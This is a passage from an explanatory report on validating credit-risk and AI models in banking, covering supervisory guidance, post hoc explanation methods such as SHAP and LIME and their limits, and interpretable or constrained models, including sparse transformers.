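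Four other firms, which used AI for new purposes such as summarising calls or auditing financial advice, did change their practices. All four extended human review to the new uses and made contingency plans for system failures, and two introduced protocols and software to make models easier to explain. The ninth firm avoided AI because its existing models were transparent and worked well.

The investment firms probably coped because they can often compare a forecast with market prices within days or weeks, so back-testing still works, and because staff can stop a bad trade. A mortgage lender may wait years to learn that its model misjudged borrowers. Even the investment firms that had changed nothing expected strain if they gave AI more autonomy or applied it to new areas, especially in dealings with clients.

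The interviews are weak evidence that existing frameworks catch errors. McGee recorded what people said about their firms and did not test any models. None of the interviewees worked in a risk team, and McGee acknowledges that nine interviews were probably too few to capture the range of industry practice. Several interviewees admitted that a convincing but wrong output can fool a human reviewer.

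McGee's finding is most plausible for a bank that replaces its default regression with boosted trees, using the same data for the same decision. In that case, most of the tests in the table still apply in some form. The finding offers little reassurance about language models that do work no model did before.

### The official wording in 2011, 2021 and 2026

Supervisors have responded to the dilemma differently. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates bars firms from treating a third-party model as fit for purpose if they do not fully understand it, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. US agencies have instead broadened what counts as evidence of conceptual soundness.

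In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected developers to document evidence for every choice, "including the overall theoretical construction, key assumptions, data, and specific mathematical calculations". Validators were to analyse this evidence critically, compare the model with alternative theories and check that the developers' judgment was consistent with published research. Where appropriate, banks were also to vary the model's inputs and parameters and check that the output stayed within an expected range. A validator can calculate how raising a model's debt coefficient from 2 to 2.2 should change its output, but nobody can say how changing a single parameter of a large language model should change what it produces.

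The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for bank examiners published in August 2021, addressed AI directly. The OCC conceded that the conceptual soundness of some complex models may be difficult to evaluate because their "underlying theory and logic may not be transparent". It added transparency and explainability to what validators should assess, and said the appropriate level of explainability depends on a model's use and the risk involved. For significant decisions, such as whether to grant credit, it still wanted banks to have a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions". Examiners were to ask how a bank had tried to gain that understanding, what limitations it had found and which compensating controls it used.

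Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that matching scrutiny to risk makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because complexity raises a model's risk rating.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies revised their guidance, which still has validators assess a model's design, assumptions and data. But it treats evaluating theoretical construction as important for "some models" and suggests that interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical" for others. In 2011, the agencies had discussed benchmarking mainly as part of ongoing monitoring. The revised passage on conceptual soundness also no longer mentions published research or sensitivity analysis.

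The new wording reflects a broader change in style. In *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026), the law firm Davis Polk says many people considered the 2011 text overly prescriptive and describes the replacement as more principles-based. The change is realistic, since few validators could state the theory behind 300 boosted trees. But the agencies did not specify in the passage which interpretability measures would count.

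Benchmarking is also a poor substitute for theory if both models learned from the same flawed data. In the example of the repayment pause, a boosted tree model and a second tree model would both give debt little weight, and their agreement would not be evidence that either was sound. A regression would be a more useful benchmark because reviewers could see the problem in its coefficient on debt. But it would not show whether the patterns that only the trees had found were sound.

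The 2026 wording suits models that are hard to interpret, but the guidance excludes generative AI, which includes large language models. The OCC withdrew its 2021 handbook on the day the guidance came out, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November 2026, the OCC gave examiners a separate framework for AI, meant to supplement existing model risk practices, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

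### Six reviews for a generative model

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a way to apply the 2011 framework to language models that write text. They list six reviews under conceptual soundness. One of their examples of a use is a tool that summarises customers' complaint calls, for which the reviews might work as follows:

- **Literature:** Validators study what researchers have found about the underlying model's abilities and weaknesses, and ask why the developers chose it.
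- **Data quality:** They check that the test calls represent the bank's actual calls, that people labelled them consistently and that the system does not leak personal information.
- **Specification:** They examine the prompt (the instructions given to the model), any further training on the bank's data and the settings that control the random choice of words. They also check that a long transcript fits within the model's input limit.
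- **Explainability:** They try to trace each fact in a summary to a passage in the transcript.
- **Fairness:** They compare the quality of summaries for different groups of customers.
- **Benchmarking:** They compare the tool with a simpler one that copies important sentences from the transcript, to see whether the more complex model is worth having.

Most of these reviews concern choices the bank made, which validators can examine closely. For example, they can read the prompt and notice that it contains no request for complaints about fees. They have much less access to what the model learned before the bank obtained it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the data used to train the underlying model.

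Only the explainability review deals directly with how the model turns a transcript into a summary, and it is the least developed of the six. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say existing methods for estimating each input's influence require heavy computation or can only score individual words. Tracing facts to their sources helps with one summary at a time, but explaining the model's behavior in general, they write, "perhaps requires a paradigm shift" in what explainability means for generative models. They suggest profiling the model's outputs on carefully chosen test cases, but say the area needs considerable research.

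A summarising tool could therefore pass all six reviews and still leave out a customer's most serious complaint. Validators could show that the complaint was in the transcript and that the prompt asked for it. They could then reword the prompt and test the tool again, but they could not identify which step in the model's calculation dropped the complaint.

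## Explanations computed after the model has been built

A bank that cannot follow a model's calculation can still run the model repeatedly and record how the output changes with the inputs. Most post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is built, depend on this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that SHAP and rankings of a model's inputs by importance were the most widely used methods among the UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed in 2024. Validators mostly need global explanations, which describe a model's behavior across all borrowers. A refused applicant needs a local explanation, which concerns one borrower's result.

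### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the model's prediction for one borrower and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. It treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and applies a rule from game theory for sharing what the players produce together.

Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in the group S, measured from the average prediction. The Shapley value of input i is

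φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes, over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

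Suppose that low income alone adds 10 points to a borrower's risk score, missed payments alone add 20, and both together add 50. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Points from low income | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low income joins first | 10 | 40 |
| Missed payments join first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The attributions of 20 and 30 add up to 50, as they should. But separately the two facts add only 30 points, and the other 20 come from their combination. The formula splits those 20 points equally between the two inputs, so the attributions don't show the interaction. A different model, in which low income always adds 20 points and missed payments always add 30, would have the same attributions. Yet if the borrower's income recovered, the score would fall by 30 points in the first model and by 20 in the second.

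A model normally needs a value for every input, so software cannot simply leave one out. SHAP fills the gap with values from a reference group of borrowers and averages the resulting predictions. The choice of group matters even for a regression. In the default equation, an input's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the borrower's value and the group's average. Take the borrower with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments:

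- All applicants average a debt ratio of 0.2 and 1.3 missed payments. Compared with them, debt adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the log-odds and missed payments add 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so debt is the main reason for the high risk.
- Applicants who barely passed average a debt ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment. Compared with them, debt adds 0.2 and missed payments add 0.7, so missed payments are the main reason.

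### LIME, counterfactuals and effect plots

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighborhood of a single borrower:

1. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the borrower's data.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the results. The coefficients are the explanation.

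The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. In the small network from the previous sections, the coefficient on the debt ratio is 2 up to a ratio of 0.6 and 5 above it. For a borrower at 0.5, copies at 0.45 and 0.55 give the correct local coefficient of 2. Copies at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, equally weighted, give a coefficient of 3, which is not the network's coefficient for any borrower.

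A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The software searches for it by altering the inputs, rerunning the model and keeping the closest case with a different outcome. Suppose a bank uses the default regression and refuses anyone whose default probability is 25% or more. Our borrower, at 35%, would have been approved with a debt ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5, or with one missed payment instead of two. To decide which change is smaller, someone has to choose how large a change in debt ratio counts as equal to one missed payment. The borrower can still repay debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

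Accumulated local effects plots are global explanations. They show how predictions change, on average, along the range of one input. For the debt ratio, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the range into intervals, such as 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8.
2. For each borrower in an interval, compute the prediction with the ratio at the lower end and again at the upper end, leaving the other inputs alone.
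3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right and plot the running total.

For the small network, the average differences in log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, so the running totals are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8. The plot becomes steeper after 0.6, and a validator can ask whether that is plausible. The method moves each borrower only within one interval, so it mostly avoids unrealistic cases, such as one borrower's tiny income combined with another's enormous mortgage. But averages can hide opposite effects. If more debt raised the predicted risk of half the borrowers and lowered that of the other half by the same amount, the plot would be flat. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a related plot that reveals such differences by drawing a separate curve for each borrower.

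All four methods relate inputs to outputs and skip the intermediate results. Some versions use the model's internal workings to save time. For example, one version of SHAP uses the structure of decision trees, and a method called Integrated Gradients uses the network's slopes, but these too report only how much each input contributed to the output. All of these methods would give identical explanations for the two networks described earlier, one of which has a unit's parameters doubled and the next multiplier halved. A validator therefore cannot use them to trace a fault to a component, which analysts can do with a value-at-risk model.

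### Tests on 3,000 refused applicants

The main experiments on these methods date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly used boosted trees, random forests and fairly small neural networks. The most relevant to banks is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. The team trained models, some with hundreds of inputs, on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default exceeded 10% and treated them as refused. Five technology companies and the researchers' own open-source tools each identified four inputs as the drivers of each refusal.

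The researchers checked these answers in two ways. In the look-alike test, they searched the data for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named inputs. If the model accepted the look-alike, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favor, and reran the model. The averages for the complex models were:

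| How the tool chose four inputs | Look-alikes accepted | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

SHAP did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better. The results also depended on how SHAP tools ranked inputs. Some ranked them by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, so they could list a fact in the applicant's favor as a reason for refusal. With those tools, the model accepted between 15% and 24% of the look-alikes.

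The good result in the look-alike test is partly due to correlations between inputs. Two applicants with the same record of late mortgage payments probably resemble each other in many other ways, and the model may be responding to those. When Blattner and colleagues changed only the four inputs that SHAP had identified, the predicted probability of default fell by about four percentage points on average, and most applicants were still refused. A complex model gives each of its hundreds of inputs a small weight, so four of them rarely determine the outcome.

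Correlated inputs also explain much of the disagreement between tools. A model may contain separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different ones. Blattner and colleagues grouped related inputs and found that most disagreements among the accurate tools disappeared.

The researchers did not know the true reasons for any prediction, so they could compare tools only with each other, with random inputs and with closely correlated ones. They note that their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender's own models would. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2025), whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, also assess reliability on credit decisions. They compare SHAP with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when an analyst shuffles one input's values among the borrowers.

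### Attributions and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the attribution for debt can be positive even when less debt would not lower the predicted risk. The theorem covers any method with two properties, completeness and linearity, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the borrower's prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

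In the simplest case, a model's only input is the borrower's debt ratio. Suppose the average predicted risk is 25%, and a borrower with a debt ratio of 0.5 has a predicted risk of 35%. Completeness requires the whole difference of 10 percentage points to be attributed to the debt ratio. That attribution is the same whether predicted risk is still rising at a ratio of 0.5 or peaked at 0.4 and is falling. If it is falling, a borrower who repaid a little debt would get a higher predicted risk.

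The general theorem concerns tests that use attributions to decide between two claims about a model, for example that its output responds to an input or that it does not. Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a response that exists, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports none. For the least favorable models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which reaches this limit. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 could have a specificity of at most 0.1. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently away from the borrower's data, as neural networks can, and a reference group that includes people unlike the borrower. It does not apply to linear models, whose attributions reveal their behavior.

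A worst-case theorem shows that the inference can't be guaranteed, but it might still be reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output responded strongly to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was comparable to guessing on the images.

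These results seem to contradict Blattner and colleagues, who found SHAP better than LIME, but the two groups asked different questions. A method scores well on the look-alike test if it names the inputs that go along with refusal and everything correlated with them. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what happens when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. SHAP's reference group helps little with that question because it brings in predictions for people very different from the borrower.

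Their proposed remedy is to change the model's inputs and rerun it. They calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting whether 5% changes to ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works best when the bank already knows which changes it cares about.

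### When the explainer has something to gain

A bank that refuses a loan has an interest in giving an explanation the applicant cannot contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc methods leave the bank too much freedom to find one, because it can choose the method, the settings, the reference group and even the model, and each choice can be defensible.

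Their demonstrations show how much these choices matter:

- **Method:** Four methods explained a boosted tree model's prediction for the same person. SHAP gave the first of 12 inputs a large role, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth.
- **Counterfactual:** On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
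- **Model:** Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree model also worked for a logistic regression trained on the same data.
- **Reference group:** In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost the entire attribution from one input to the other.

Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, and trained it again on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. This is a serious problem for a validator assessing conceptual soundness, because a plausible explanation may not show that the model has learned anything.

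Most of these demonstrations use small public datasets and a few selected cases. They show that a lender could choose the explanation that suits it, but they don't show that lenders do this. A supervisor could limit this freedom by fixing the method and the reference group in advance, and by requiring lenders to pass tests like those of Blattner and colleagues. Several methods might still pass, and the lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with enough access to test the explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions themselves.

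They consider the same methods useful when everyone wants the truth, as when developers debug their own model. Validation falls between the two situations. Developers know the model best but may want it approved, so validators have good reason to choose the method and reference group themselves.

Researchers have fixed some of these weaknesses. Bordt and colleagues cite work on choosing LIME's neighborhood in a principled way and on measuring the uncertainty of its coefficients. But in September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still listed inaccuracy, instability and the lack of any accepted measure of correctness among the limitations. Instability here means that a small change in a borrower's data can produce a drastically different explanation.

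### Loan files with thousands of tokens

The methods are even weaker on language models. The Shapley formula covers every group of inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of groups. Two inputs have four groups, and 20 have about a million. If each token is an input, a loan file of 2,000 tokens has 2^2000 groups, or about 10^602, too many for any computer to work through.

SHAP software therefore samples some of the groups. For tables with about ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 samples. For images, they judged that there were too many groups of pixels for an accurate approximation, so they had the software block out whole patches. An analyst could treat a loan file the same way by dividing it into ten passages and running the model on all 1,024 combinations. Explaining one answer this way would require processing about a million tokens, and the result would show only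 which passages mattered.

Even exact attributions can mislead when one passage changes the meaning of another. Suppose one passage in a borrower's file reports missed payments, and another explains that the bank recorded them by mistake. Given only the first passage, the model adds 30 points to the risk score. Given only the second, or both, it correctly adds nothing. The Shapley values are +15 for the first passage and −15 for the second, so a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the missed payments raised the borrower's score.

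Removing words also produces text that nobody would write, or reverses its meaning. Deleting "not", for example, turns "has not missed a payment" into "has missed a payment". LIME has the same problem because it relies on altered copies of the file. A search for counterfactuals has too many candidates, since a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows about 320 million ways to replace a single token in the file, most of them nonsense. An effects plot needs an input with a numerical scale, which words lack.

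All of these methods also need an output that can be compared between runs. The probability that the next token is "risky" can be compared directly, but a three-paragraph credit memo has no obvious score. If the software draws tokens at random, the same credit file may produce different memos. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Singapore's financial supervisor that established methods for explaining generative AI's output are generally lacking.

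### Reasons for refusal and signs of bad data

Post hoc explanations are most useful for models with a manageable number of named inputs, such as a boosted tree model that scores loans. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The regulations discourage listing more than four reasons and do not prescribe a method for identifying them. Blattner and colleagues explain that a lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score. In the example above, these two comparisons gave different main reasons. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of whatever method they use.

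A lender first identifies the inputs that drove the prediction and then translates them into standard reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". There is reasonably good evidence that SHAP can identify the inputs, provided it ranks them by their positive values. Blattner and colleagues could not test the translation, because the data provider had hidden the names of some inputs. A lender is certain to lose information when it condenses hundreds of inputs into four reasons.

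Blattner and colleagues asked six companies to find a realistic path to approval within a year for each of the 3,000 applicants. For the complex models, the proposed changes often failed to reverse the decision unless the researchers allowed a great many changes or impractically large ones. A lender that wants to tell applicants how to get approved should at least rerun the model with the proposed changes before sending the letter.

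Validators can also use attributions to find gross errors in the data. Suppose a faulty feed records every applicant's missed payments as zero. If the reference group comes from the same feed, missed payments will have an attribution of exactly zero for everyone, which makes no sense in a model of default. Or suppose the application number, which should have no bearing on risk, is among the most influential inputs. The developers have probably let information about the outcome leak into the data. A simple review of the inputs might catch either fault, but when a model has hundreds of inputs, attributions can help validators decide where to look first.

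Such a check can point to a possible problem in a model, but it cannot establish that the model has none. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model's output can be sensitive to an input even when that input's attribution is zero. They also cite work showing that one version of SHAP can give a large attribution to an input the model does not use, so any problem the check finds still needs to be confirmed.

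Attributions can also help with monitoring. When Blattner and colleagues applied their models to data from a different period, some tools identified inputs that accounted for much of the change in predictions and performance, but others did no better than choosing inputs at random.

### Project Noor

Supervisors have begun to develop their own tools for explaining banks' models. In August 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub launched Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a planned prototype that would let supervisors check a model's transparency, fairness and robustness themselves. It would show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in those factors. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to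 explain AI models* (2025) notes that the project imposes no mandatory framework and that banks remain responsible for explaining their models.

A year later the project had not yet released a tool. In September 2026, Eddie Yue, the head of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, said the partners expected to test the prototype the following quarter and hoped to launch it in early 2027, according to the news agency 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026). Saudi Arabia's central bank had joined by then, and the planned users now included banks as well as supervisors. *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出*, by the Hong Kong journalist 李 (2026), reports that the toolkit is meant to help both groups assess how reliable and explainable individual uses of AI are.

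## Models restricted so that their working stays readable

Developers can restrict a complex model while building it so that people can understand its intermediate results, rather than explaining the model afterwards. This makes the model somewhat less flexible and may make it less accurate.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient of a regression with a curve. For a borrower with inputs x₁ to xₙ,

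log-odds of default = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β is a constant and the developers estimate each curve f from the data. The default regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model whose curves come from boosted trees. Each small tree uses only one input, and the software cycles through the inputs many times, making a small correction at each step. The corrections for an input such as debt depend on that input alone, unlike in an ordinary boosted model, so the software can add them up into one curve. A model with thousands of trees and ten inputs therefore reduces to ten curves.

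Suppose such a model has a constant of −2.0 and these two curves:

| Debt ratio | Adds to log-odds | Missed payments | Adds to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 or more | 1.2 |
| Above 0.8 | 1.5 | | |

The borrower with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments has log-odds of −2.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 = −0.6, or a 35% probability of default, the same as in the regression. Every entry is a named term in one sum, with an expected direction and a group of borrowers to test it on. A validator can see that the first missed payment adds 0.9, the second 0.6 and the third only 0.2, a pattern that a single coefficient of 0.7 would hide.

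The validator would also notice that predicted risk falls when the debt ratio passes 0.6. Perhaps the bank used to lend to people with ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 only if they had a guarantor. The model would then underestimate the risk of a new applicant without a guarantor. A back-test on past loans would not reveal the problem, because the past borrowers in that range all had guarantors.

A purely additive model cannot represent interactions, so explainable boosting machines can include terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a validator can read as a grid. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so developers keep only the strongest few. A block-additive model is a looser alternative that sorts the inputs into groups and adds up one result per group. Buckmann and Potjagailo discuss it in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* as a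 way to build economic theory into machine learning. Collinearity remains a problem in all of these designs. If a model includes two similar measures of debt, the way it divides their effect between the two curves may be arbitrary.

### Monotonicity constraints

Developers can also let trees combine inputs freely but limit the direction in which a given input can move the prediction. With an increasing constraint on missed payments, the predicted risk can never fall when missed payments rise and the other inputs stay the same. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), two popular boosting libraries enforce such constraints mainly by restricting the splits a tree may make and the values it may assign. Suppose a tree assigns −0.2 to borrowers with fewer than two missed payments and 0.4 to the rest. The software can make the midpoint, 0.1, a ceiling for all later groups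 on the first branch and a floor for those on the second. Later splits then can't reverse the order, and if every tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too.

The guarantee holds for every possible borrower, as the sign of a coefficient does, but it covers only the direction of an effect. The size of the effect can still differ from borrower to borrower, and a validator would have to work through hundreds of trees to find it.

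A constraint can also hide a problem. In the additive example, it would flatten the dip between 0.6 and 0.8, so the validator would never ask about guarantors. Koklev recommends plotting each input's effect before and after adding constraints, and leaving inputs such as age unconstrained because their effects are often U-shaped.

### Rewriting a small ReLU network

The earlier network with one ReLU unit amounted to two linear equations, and a validator who has the weights can rewrite a larger one just as exactly. Take a network with two hidden units, A and B:

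log-odds of default = −3 + 2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments + 3 × A − 1.5 × B

A = ReLU(debt ratio − 0.6)

B = ReLU(2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments − 2)

To find the equation for one borrower, a validator replaces every unit whose sum is not positive with zero and multiplies out the rest. For the usual borrower, A's sum is −0.1 and B's is 0.4, so only B is active. B contributes 3 − 3 × debt ratio − 1.05 × missed payments. Adding this to the first three terms gives −1 × debt ratio − 0.35 × missed payments. For this borrower, that equals −1.2, which corresponds to a default probability of 23%.

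If the bank has 10,000 borrowers, the full rewriting might look like this:

| Active units | Log-odds of default | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 + 2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments | 8,900 |
| A only | −4.8 + 5 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments | 700 |
| B only | −1 × debt ratio − 0.35 × missed payments | 310 |
| A and B | −1.8 + 2 × debt ratio − 0.35 × missed payments | 90 |

The last two equations have the wrong sign on missed payments, so a third missed payment would lower our borrower's predicted risk from 23% to 18%. The validator can trace this to the multiplier of −1.5 on unit B and compare the predictions with actual defaults among the 400 borrowers affected. LIME could only have approximated these equations.

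The method works here because there are four equations, and most borrowers fall under two of them. The number of equations grows so quickly that developers who want a readable network have to keep it very small. Boosted trees have a similar problem. Sudjianto and Zhang mention work that rewrites them as a linear model with one yes-or-no input for each final group. Rewritten this way, 300 trees with eight groups each have 2,400 coefficients.

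### Accuracy lost on credit data

Koklev measured how much monotonicity constraints weaken predictions by training boosted tree models with and without them on five public datasets, using three software libraries. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a higher score is worse. The table gives relative changes averaged over the libraries, so a 2.4% loss would lower an AUC of 0.900 to 0.878.

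| Dataset | Cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

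The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The Lending Club result is the most relevant to a bank, because Koklev trained those models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The German test set had only 300 borrowers, too few to distinguish the drop in performance from chance.

AUC understates how much performance the Polish models lost. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and on a measure that focuses on finding such rare cases, performance fell by 13.6% to 16.4%. Koklev suspects that 41 constraints were too many for so few companies, though five datasets are not enough to establish the cause.

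Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed, so that higher income, for example, had to mean higher predicted risk. The average AUC loss for one library rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. Validators could use the same test to check whether developers chose the right directions.

In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints and found that the constraints pulled predictions towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who defaulted than for those who repaid, which would explain why the constrained model performed worse. For example, if a bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, a future defaulter gets a loan when the constraints lower their predicted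 risk from 27% to 24%.

In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, team members de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso put the loss of accuracy "in the second decimal", which would be more than Koklev found on loans from the same lender. They add that the constrained model predicted higher risk for some borrowers whom the unconstrained model had rated as safe, often younger people with higher incomes. The team still concluded that the constraints should not, in principle, harm access to credit, and found that both models relied on much the same inputs.

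Constrained boosted trees still add up hundreds of trees, so these studies do not measure how much performance is lost by using a fully readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) comes closer. It reports that an explainable boosting machine with ten inputs performed about as well on Lending Club loans as a boosted tree model with more than eight times as many inputs. This is encouraging, but it is only one dataset, and monotonicity also barely reduced the performance of Koklev's models on it.

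### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. She argued in part that an explanation matching a model in every case would amount to a copy of it, so a bank could use the explanation in place of the model. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the people who rely on it cannot tell which.

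Rudin also makes an empirical argument that, when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, many different models are usually about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be readable. She would therefore expect developers to look for a readable model before they use a complex one. Koklev cites a survey by Rudin and colleagues of cases in which readable models matched or beat black boxes.

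The logical point is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can help a refused applicant without reproducing the model. Validators have more reason to share Rudin's worry, because they have to judge the model as a whole.

Critics of Rudin's empirical claim can point to tasks where readable models are less accurate, such as predicting the Polish bankruptcies. A less accurate model also harms people, because the bank will refuse more borrowers who would have repaid and lend to more who cannot. Rudin could answer that Koklev tried only one kind of restriction and that a better readable model may exist. Failing to find one doesn't prove her wrong, but a bank still has to choose among the models it has. The evidence for her claim is strongest for large consumer loan portfolios with a few well-understood inputs.

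Her argument does not extend to open-ended text. Nobody has built an additive model that can summarise a complaint call, for example. The effect of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it, whereas a debt ratio means something by itself.

### Complex models as challengers

A bank with tabular data can use a readable model to make decisions and a complex one to improve the readable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors lists this approach among insurers' options, using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

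Suppose a lender scores applicants with an additive model and trains boosted trees on the same loans as a challenger. Their predictions are similar for most borrowers. But among 2,000 self-employed people with recent missed payments, the additive model predicts 240 defaults and the trees predict 380. If 370 of them defaulted, the additive model is probably missing an interaction between self-employment and missed payments. The developers can add a term for that pair of inputs, and the validator can read it like any other. The remaining difference in accuracy between the two models is an estimate of how much accuracy the bank gives up to keep its model readable.

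A complex model can also help choose the inputs for a simple one. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* trains boosted trees, uses SHAP to pick the most influential inputs, and then trains readable models on only those. SHAP's choice between two correlated inputs may be arbitrary, but a poor choice only makes the final model less accurate, because SHAP isn't used to explain decisions.

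Developers who repeat this process many times on the same loans will start to fit chance patterns in the sample, so they need fresh data for the final test. If the trees remain much more accurate after several rounds, the bank must still decide whether to accept the loss of accuracy.

### Language models with sparse weights

For text, researchers have tried to make the language model itself more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per unit, the network is less able to spread one concept across many units.

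The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about one-sixteenth the size of the circuit in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well.

In the quotation circuit, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces. A reviewer can name both units, predict their signs and follow their connections.

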